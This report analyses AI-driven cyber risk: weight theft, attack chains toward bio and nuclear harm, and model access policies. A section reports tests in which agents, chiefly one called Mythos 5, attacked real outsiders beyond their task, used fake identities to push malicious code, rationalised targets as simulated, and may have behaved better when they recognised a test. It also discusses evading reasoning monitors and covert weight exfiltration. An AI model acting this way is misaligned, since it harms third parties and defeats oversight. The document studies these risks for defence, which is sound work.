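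American officials had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when the National Security Agency advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple and others joined the call for a fast move. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is close.

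Advising an immediate change is consistent with saying the threat isn't immediate if the attack is still too expensive for most people or if nobody else has found it yet. Safety that depends on nobody else finding the attack would be fragile. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, and they note in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a method, so patient records that a clinic sends today could be exposed later.

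Outsiders can't check any of this, but they can see that Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier still. Doing this only for show would be expensive, so the companies probably take the risk seriously. The wholesaler will get most of its new cryptography through browser and operating system updates, but its old gateway may never be updated.

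### Reasons to expect less damage

People have predicted a cyber catastrophe for a long time. In 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". PauseAI quotes a finding that over 93% of cybersecurity experts thought a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" likely within two years. The figure appears to come from a World Economic Forum survey of January 2023. If so, the two years ended in January 2025, by which time there had been costly attacks but none that most people would call a catastrophe on that scale.

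This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of imminent disaster, but it is weak evidence against a moderate risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% every year, the chance of having none in the fourteen years from 2012 to 2026 would still be 49%. For nearly all of that time, attackers also had no model that could write exploits reliably.

Manual fallbacks are stronger evidence because they have worked in real attacks. Ukraine's engineers closed the breakers by hand, and ICBC's staff used a USB stick. But a fallback works only while people still know how to use it, and it usually handles less than the normal system. The London hospitals could test some blood without Synnovis's computers, but not enough. A fallback that depends on borrowing staff or equipment from neighbours also fails if the neighbours have the same flaw.

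Repair can also be quick. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its whole network to NotPetya and rebuilt it in about ten days. Maersk was lucky that a power cut had taken a machine in Ghana offline before the malware could reach it, because that machine held the only surviving copy of a crucial directory.

Martin reports that the NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems, can watch and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The NCSC says defenders will get this advantage only if they invest in it. A British government project that used AI to search the government's own networks found hundreds of potential security issues, and the NCSC is spending £70 million on a centre that will look for flaws across the country's infrastructure. A power company might not use its advantage if nobody makes it pay for better security.

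Attackers also have reasons to hold back. A state that breaks into another country's grid can use its access only once before the defenders close it, and it risks retaliation, so in peacetime it may prefer to wait. In a war it has much less reason to wait. Ransomware gangs want victims who can pay, and they don't want to attract an army's attention. When the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down a major American fuel pipeline and drivers queued for petrol. DarkSide then announced that it only wanted money and would vet its partners' targets.

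That kind of restraint requires someone to check the list of targets. An agent that attacks two thousand small companies in a weekend could block a dialysis supplier's orders without anyone in the gang knowing what the company sells.

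## Following an attack into weapons, stolen models and uncontrolled AI agents

A ransomware gang has usually finished once the victim pays. Other intruders could use a break-in as a first step toward something worse, such as stealing a dangerous AI model or corrupting the data a government uses to detect missiles. These chains have more links than the wholesaler's, and the evidence is much stronger for some links than for others. A link is "observed" if it has happened outside a test, "tested" if researchers have made it happen in an experiment, and "conjecture" if only argument supports it.

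### Stolen models

A closed model's weights are files, so a thief who copies them effectively has an open-weight model, without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. In 2024 RAND warned that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that the thief could remove the remaining safeguards and share the unrestricted version with others.

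| Link | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Getting into an AI company or one of its suppliers | Observed |
| Reaching model weights | Observed in part, at a hosting company |
| Copying a whole frontier model unnoticed | Tested in part |
| Removing the refusals and running the model | Observed with open-weight models |
| Doing harm that a free model could not have done | Conjecture |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen, but a breach has since come close at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins in October 2026. In the second, the intruders came through an outside cloud provider, reached Fireworks' development machines and ran their own work on them. Greig reports that datasets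 and "other AI-related data" were stolen. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the intruders also accessed incomplete model weights belonging to customers.

Fireworks mostly hosts open-weight models, so these were probably customers' own versions of models that anyone can download. The thieves may not have wanted them. 林 links the breach to a trade in which criminals resell AI access that their victims are paying for, at a cost of up to $100,000 a day. For most criminals, that is easier than running a stolen frontier model, which needs expensive hardware. But a group that can take over AI computers could run the model on those instead of buying its own.

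Thieves can take know-how as well as weights. In September 2026, someone offered source code from the French developer Mistral for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that it closely resembled code leaked in May. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it. This makes know-how harder to protect than weights, but the thief still has to train a model with it.

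#### How well companies can guard the weights

RAND's 2024 study, which Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises, identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes the levels by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
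| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable institutions, in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The same institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, they can expect to keep out a gang but not a determined intelligence service. The levels depend on what attackers can do, so a company at level 3 becomes less safe if a model gives a gang some of the skills of an intelligence service. The takeovers of AISI's Zero Energy range give some idea of this risk, though a real AI company would have a security team watching.

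Frontier models are very large, which gives that team some time. The time a thief needs to get one out is roughly:

time = size of the weights / (compression × rate at which data can leave unnoticed)

If a model's weights fill 1,600 gigabytes and an intruder can send out one gigabyte an hour without attracting attention, copying them takes 1,600 hours, or about 67 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) tested how far a thief could shrink the files first. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can unpack the files later. Without the speed requirement, the researchers shrank the files more than sixteenfold with little loss, which would cut the copying time in this example to about four days.

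The same research examines defences, including making weights harder to compress and marking them so that investigators can recognise a stolen copy. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes checking a model's outgoing answers, since an intruder could hide pieces of the weights in them. The checks are meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Securing buildings and the supply of hardware would also help protect the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects this to take years.

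#### What a theft would add

A thief who steals a released model gets its abilities perhaps 4 to 7 months before an open-weight model offers them. If the developer uses the model internally for three months before release and the thief steals it at the start of that period, the lead is 7 to 10 months. An intelligence service has a good reason to keep the model to itself, since sharing it would help rivals and reveal the theft, but a criminal group could sell copies, which would spread the harm much further.

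Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove this risk, because the weights exist as soon as training ends. It may even make the model more attractive to steal, as there is no other way to get it.

### Biological weapons

An intruder could steal sensitive research from a laboratory, or interfere with the checks on people who order DNA. Spies have already stolen such research. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian intelligence of hacking organisations that were developing COVID-19 vaccines, and later that year intruders took vaccine documents from the European Medicines Agency. These thefts show that hackers can steal biological research. The thieves seem to have wanted vaccines and influence, and neither case led to a weapon.

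The second involves companies that make DNA to order. Many of them, often voluntarily, check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel warned in 2020, with support from a limited test, that intruders could tamper with orders. Microsoft researchers later found a gap in widely used screening software and worked with its suppliers on a fix before publishing in 2025. Screening software has flaws and patches like any other software, so an AI model that is good at finding flaws could help attackers or defenders. There is no public case of anyone hacking a screening system to obtain something dangerous.

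An attacker who fully succeeds at this stage has data or material but no weapon. The remaining work is physical and takes trained people, equipment and time. A failed attempt can set the work back by months or infect the people doing it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts at biological weapons failed, and it killed people with chemical ones. The case shows how much can go wrong after this stage, though it is only one case, and a state or a better-organised group might do better.

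AI could weaken this barrier by giving scientific advice, and for that purpose a stolen model matters more than stolen laboratory data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. A thief could remove those safeguards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a sudden jump in models' biological abilities as plausible within six to twelve months. That is still conjecture, and so is the claim that advice alone would get a small group through the physical work.

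A cyberattack can also cause biological harm in a more ordinary way, without a weapon. In March 2020, an attack forced the university hospital in Brno, which had one of the largest COVID-19 testing laboratories in the Czech Republic, to shut down its computer network. An attack like this delays test results during an outbreak, so infected people may keep meeting others. Every step in this chain has happened before, and current AI models are good at most of them.

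### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states use satellites and radar to watch for missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. An intruder in these systems could make that decision worse by adding false data or removing true data.

False warnings of attack and loss of contact with missiles have both happened by accident. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve more. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut launch crews' normal contact with 50 American missiles for about 45 minutes.

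Checking other sensors works well against accidental false alarms because unrelated systems rarely fail together. If satellites and radar each produced a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of each other, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years. An intruder who controlled the data from both could make them agree at any time, and the officers would see two sensors confirming an attack that did not exist.

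Nobody outside government has shown that an intruder could do this, but there is evidence for nearby links:

- During the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, intruders reached networks at the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said they had reached only its business systems.
- The Stuxnet malware, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection. It damaged centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.
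- In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal spending, reported that testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the new weapon systems they examined. One two-person team got into a system within an hour.

Stuxnet is the closest case, because its makers crossed a gap between networks and falsified what operators saw. But they were states with plenty of time and detailed knowledge of the plant. Warning systems are also presumably among the best-defended targets, and AI's abilities are least proven against those. A general-purpose agent that falsifies missile data is therefore much more speculative than one that steals a company's files.

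#### An intrusion that looks like preparation

An intruder could also cause a crisis without changing any data. A government that finds malware in its nuclear command network can't easily tell whether a foreign state was collecting information or preparing to disable the network before an attack. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in 2018 that the danger is greater because some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that hacked one of these to gain an advantage in a conventional war might appear to be preparing for a nuclear one.

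AI could add to this danger even if it can't reach the most secret systems. If many more groups can make competent intrusions, a government will find more of them during a crisis, including some in important systems, and will have to work out which ones a hostile state ordered. Foreign spying on military networks is well documented, but the public record contains no case in which a government prepared to use nuclear weapons because of an intrusion. The step from finding malware to expecting a nuclear attack remains conjecture, and it would require several officials in a row to choose the most frightening explanation.

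### AI agents that go beyond their instructions

So far, a person has intended each attack, but an AI agent could also attack someone because that looks like a way to complete its task.

An operator controls an agent mainly through software. Passwords limit which accounts it can open, a sandbox limits which machines it can reach, and logs let people see what it did. An agent that can't get past these controls can damage only what it has permission to access, but one that can find and exploit flaws may also reach what the controls protect, and the controls themselves. Hacking skill doesn't give an agent a reason to break the rules, but it makes the consequences worse if the agent breaks them.

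#### The AISI test of July 2026

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. It left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

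In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but it concluded that in several cases alert people, rather than technical barriers, had prevented it.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The team spotted the traffic through general monitoring, as nobody had set up monitoring of the agents during the test.

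The test conditions partly explain this behavior. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. But Mythos 5 also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also stresses that the agents didn't escape, since it had given them internet access, and that none tried to attack AISI's own systems. Customers could not buy either model in the form AISI tested.

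Other developers had similar trouble. Anthropic found four incidents in tests by an outside partner, who had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a mistake had left it connected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems during tests that July, and calls this a "warning shot". According to Barry's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, benchmarks and expert opinion had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack, but it was new for them to do so without being asked.

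OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in four days after Hugging Face announced it. If the victim had been a foreign military network, its owners would have had those four days to guess who was attacking them and why, while the agents' operator didn't know it was involved.

#### Why Mythos 5 did it

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. If that had been a reasonable mistake, clearer information should have stopped it. Researchers at AISI tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

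After about four additions, when the researchers asked, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. An operator would normally put such a rule in the agent's instructions, where it might work better than in notes.

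Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning. It gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and they found no cases where it gave equally bad reasons for the opposite conclusion. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use those assistants too. They suspect that training had rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training that could confirm this.

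This kind of reasoning also weakens a common safeguard, in which a second program checks an agent's reasoning for bad intentions. If the reasoning calls the target a simulation, the program may not flag it. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason.

#### Whether newer models are safer

The researchers then gave eight models 100 invented security challenges, again in simulation, and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

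| Model | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The OpenAI models became worse with each release, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the same trend in September. The Astra figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning correctly stated that the results it received were fabricated. The model might behave differently if it believed the victims were real.

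Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved better in testing, but they also raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate a real improvement from good behaviour that depends on recognising the test. A model that behaves well for the second reason may not do so in ordinary use.

The models' stated reasons for stopping matter at least as much as the percentages. Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly stopped because the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of 0% is therefore not very reassuring. A more skilled model with the same tendencies would get past some of those obstacles, which may partly explain the change from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

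Escaping its operators for good would take more than an agent breaking rules to finish a task. The agent would have to copy its own weights out, find computers to run on, pay for them or steal them, and avoid people trying to shut it down. Copying the weights would be the same theft as before, but committed by an agent that already has access to the system. Agents have broken into other organisations during tests, and criminals have stolen AI computing time, but no public report describes an agent completing the whole sequence outside a test. It is also conjecture that an agent would try to stay free, as the agents in AISI's test were trying to solve the challenge.

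### Whether the dangers compound

The probabilities of the links in a chain multiply, as they do for the steps of a cyber range, so the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely link. This is a good reason to distrust an account that moves quickly from a hacked laboratory to a pandemic, because however likely the hack is, the pandemic can't be more likely than the physical work succeeding.

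But the rule applies to each attempt, and some attempts are easy to repeat. If the weakest link in an attack succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. AI makes break-ins easier to repeat, so a low success rate at a digital step offers less protection than it used to. AI helps much less with repeating laboratory work, where a low success rate still protects almost as well as before.

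Several chains may also begin with the same link. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an intruder has a 20% chance each year of getting into an important network, and that three kinds of harm could follow.

| Path | Chance of the harm after a break-in | Yearly chance | Yearly chance if break-ins halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

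Halving the chance of a break-in halves all three risks, while halving the chance of a later link on path B reduces only B's risk. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to find the steps that attackers find hardest and stop models from helping with those. This is sound advice for limiting what a model could add, since raising a link's probability from 1% to 10% makes the chain ten times as likely, while raising it from 80% to 90% hardly matters. But the hardest step isn't always the best place for defence. Halving the probability of any link halves that of its chain, so a link that several chains share deserves extra attention even if attackers find it easy.

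The table oversimplifies the overlap, though. An AI company, a DNA supplier and a missile-warning centre have separate networks, and securing one does not secure the others. Attacks on them draw on the same skills and exploit some of the same software. If a university laboratory uses the same gateway that let criminals into the dialysis wholesaler, the same patch would protect both. That patch would help a warning centre with its own specialised equipment much less.

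Hacking is also only one route to some of these harms. If a share f of a risk depends on hacking, and better security cuts successful hacking by a share g, the risk falls by f × g. For example, if security halves successful hacking but only 5% of the risk of biological weapons depends on hacking, that risk falls by 2.5%, because a group with its own scientists doesn't need to hack anyone. If 80% of the risk of stolen model weights comes from hacking and the rest from dishonest employees, that risk falls by 40%. Faulty hardware and sunlight mistaken for a missile launch would still cause false nuclear alarms.

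The shared-link argument is therefore strongest for stolen models and for agents that go beyond their instructions, where a bad intention or a badly trained model usually harms outsiders through hacking. It is weaker for nuclear and biological weapons. These weapons could kill so many people that even a small percentage cut in the risk could save many lives, but nobody knows the percentages well enough to make a useful estimate of the benefit.

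## Choosing who gets a new model, and when

The developer of a model that can break into networks has options between selling it to everyone and withholding it. The developer can give the model to a few dozen companies, sell the public a version that refuses certain work, or give each customer only as much hacking ability as the customer can justify.

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs | How it fails | A sign that it has failed |
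|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Misuse by customers | Defenders get no help from it | A thief takes the weights, or a rival releases something as good | A comparable model appears elsewhere |
| Vetted defenders only | Misuse by strangers | Everyone else waits | The chosen few can't fix enough in time, or one of them leaks access | Unfixed flaws pile up, or requests arrive from unexpected places |
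| Tiers of trusted access | Users getting more ability than their work needs | Paperwork, identity checks and delay | Reviewers approve an impostor or turn away a real defender | Approved accounts attack systems they have no right to test, or queues grow |
| General release with safeguards | Most misuse by ordinary customers | Blocks on harmless work | Someone finds a bypass that works for many kinds of attack | The same bypass turns up in many banned accounts |
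| Open weights | Dependence on one company, but not misuse | The developer can't take the model back | Users remove the safeguards | Investigators find the model in real attacks |

Keeping a model entirely in-house gains time, but nobody outside the company can use that time to fix anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests, and OpenAI was selling it to the public well before any open-weight model came close. If Anthropic had not shared Mythos Preview with anyone, most software makers would have had no more warning than attackers.

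### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to eleven launch partners through Project Glasswing: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. After using up their free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

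On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

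Choosing partners by how many people they reach makes sense for shared software, since one repair can protect everyone who installs it. It works less well for organisations that run their own systems. Only about sixteen countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so a national power company in any other country would rarely rank high by reach, however badly its country needed it.

The programme's clearest weakness has been getting flaws fixed. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. The programme also can't grow by invitation indefinitely, because Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the programme by June.

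### The three tiers of October 2026

Anthropic used applications to admit more people. Its Cyber Verification Program had offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, the program reopened with three levels, all of which include the company's strongest models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
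| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

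Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants for that tier, who must show what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself to qualify. At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

Individuals have to show a government-issued photo ID. To get Red Team Access, a small security-testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document. These requirements are hard for an impostor to fake, but they also exclude competent firms that are less than a year old. A new firm could use Defense Access in the meantime, which would let it confirm a flaw but not carry out a full penetration test.

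#### Leaked and resold access

Vetting shows who a customer is, but it can't rule out a dishonest employee or a stolen password. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. With Glasswing's first 50 organisations, the chance of at least one such leak in a year is about 5%. With 200, it is 18%. With 100,000, the expected number is about a hundred leaks a year. A programme of that size can't prevent every leak, so it has to catch them quickly.

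Criminals already steal logins for paid AI services and buy access from illegal resellers. Anthropic requires approved organisations to use a second proof of identity at login. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic tightens both rules for Defense Access and stops accepting long-lived keys.

A key that expires after seven days still gives a thief time to attack many networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest range, so an attacker with a similar model could attempt ten such networks one after another in that time, and many more in parallel. Monitoring therefore matters more than the expiry date. Anthropic keeps records of what most approved users do, but some organisations are exempt, and a leak from one of those would be harder to spot.

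The company also limits resale by legitimate customers. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, who may see the finished work but can't instruct the model directly.

### One model under two names

In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

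The split began with version 5 on 9 June. Anthropic fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they flag a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when testers didn't try to evade the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts, outsiders found no universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that unlocks a whole class of harmful help, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

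A universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards is the failure to watch for, because it would turn Fable into something close to Mythos for whoever had it. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent this completely, so it aims to make a bypass slow and expensive enough that it can catch the attacker before the bypass succeeds. It also keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

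#### What safeguards cost defenders

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who slips slightly past the classifiers still gets nothing dangerous. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, but even a rate that low can affect far more harmless sessions than attacks. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and the classifiers stop 99% of those and wrongly stop 4% of the rest. They would stop 99 attacks and about 40,000 harmless sessions. Only about one in 400 blocked sessions would be an attack, so a block by itself is poor evidence for banning anyone.

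Professional network defenders are much more likely than other users to be among the 40,000, because their requests often look like an attacker's. In August, many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even approved users of Anthropic's programme can expect some blocks on permitted work. Developers can reduce false blocks over time, however. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update that substantially reduced them for biology.

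#### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI responded to the refusals with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted defenders. It is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved users, which the company divided into two tiers in August. Most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes as offering general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work.

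GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", went through the same programme. Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with access to its full hacking abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It had already delayed the release by some weeks. OpenAI planned to extend advanced cyber work to Daybreak Blue afterwards.

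Fortune (2026) reported that on 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of business customers and promised it to paying users within days, in a version that refuses "advanced cybersecurity tasks". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, but OpenAI warned that they might also flag legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the same rating, so OpenAI has the same reason to keep its strongest hacking abilities out of the public version.

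Glasswing gave defenders a nine-week lead, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5. Astra's first customers had access only days before the public. But because Astra's public version refuses advanced cyber work, approved defenders keep their lead in hacking ability until someone bypasses the safeguards or an equally capable open-weight model is released. This arrangement is better for everyone who wants the model for other purposes, but it depends far more on the safeguards than Glasswing did, because Glasswing could keep outsiders away by not giving them accounts.

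### Staging an open release

Even the publisher of an open-weight model can release it in stages, as Z.ai and Moonshot did when they held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few weeks. During such a delay, the company can see how customers misuse the model and can still decide not to publish the weights.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after an open-weight model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Closed American models have proved easier for the government to stop.

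### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write code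 demonstrating the same exploit.

If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release, and said the company's dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

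Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. By the company's own evidence, this protection was not worth the extra false blocks, because weaker models would already do what the classifier prevents.

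Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four points: how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they need, and how easily others can get them. Amazon's method would score close to zero on the first point. If someone other than the developer did the scoring, an agreed scale like this would have let both sides argue about something more specific than whether the company was reckless.

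#### The legal basis

Export rules normally cover goods or technology that leave the country, but they also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that these rules cover using a model over the internet, since the user never receives its weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology did not count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign companies can distil a model from its answers. But the rules exclude compiled programs, even though people can extract the underlying technology from them with effort. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

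### Whether the government's review is a licence

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Because this period comes before the limited release, the public may wait much longer than the 30 days that press accounts often describe. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

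On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default".

Critics with different politics call this a licence in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof of its earlier warning that the voluntary programme was really compulsory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company can freely decline after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Just Security, an online law journal, however, emphasises that the order creates no licence and that the president couldn't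 lawfully create one without statutory authority. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* regrets that the order creates no licence, because it builds the test that a mandatory review would need and then rules such a review out.

The order's text supports the second group, but the events of June mostly support the first. OpenAI changed its launch because officials asked, then waited for their approval. Anthropic's case doesn't fit well with the idea that the government punished a company for refusing to take part, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still lost both models. Other developers could reasonably conclude that cooperation lowers the risk of an order but doesn't remove it.

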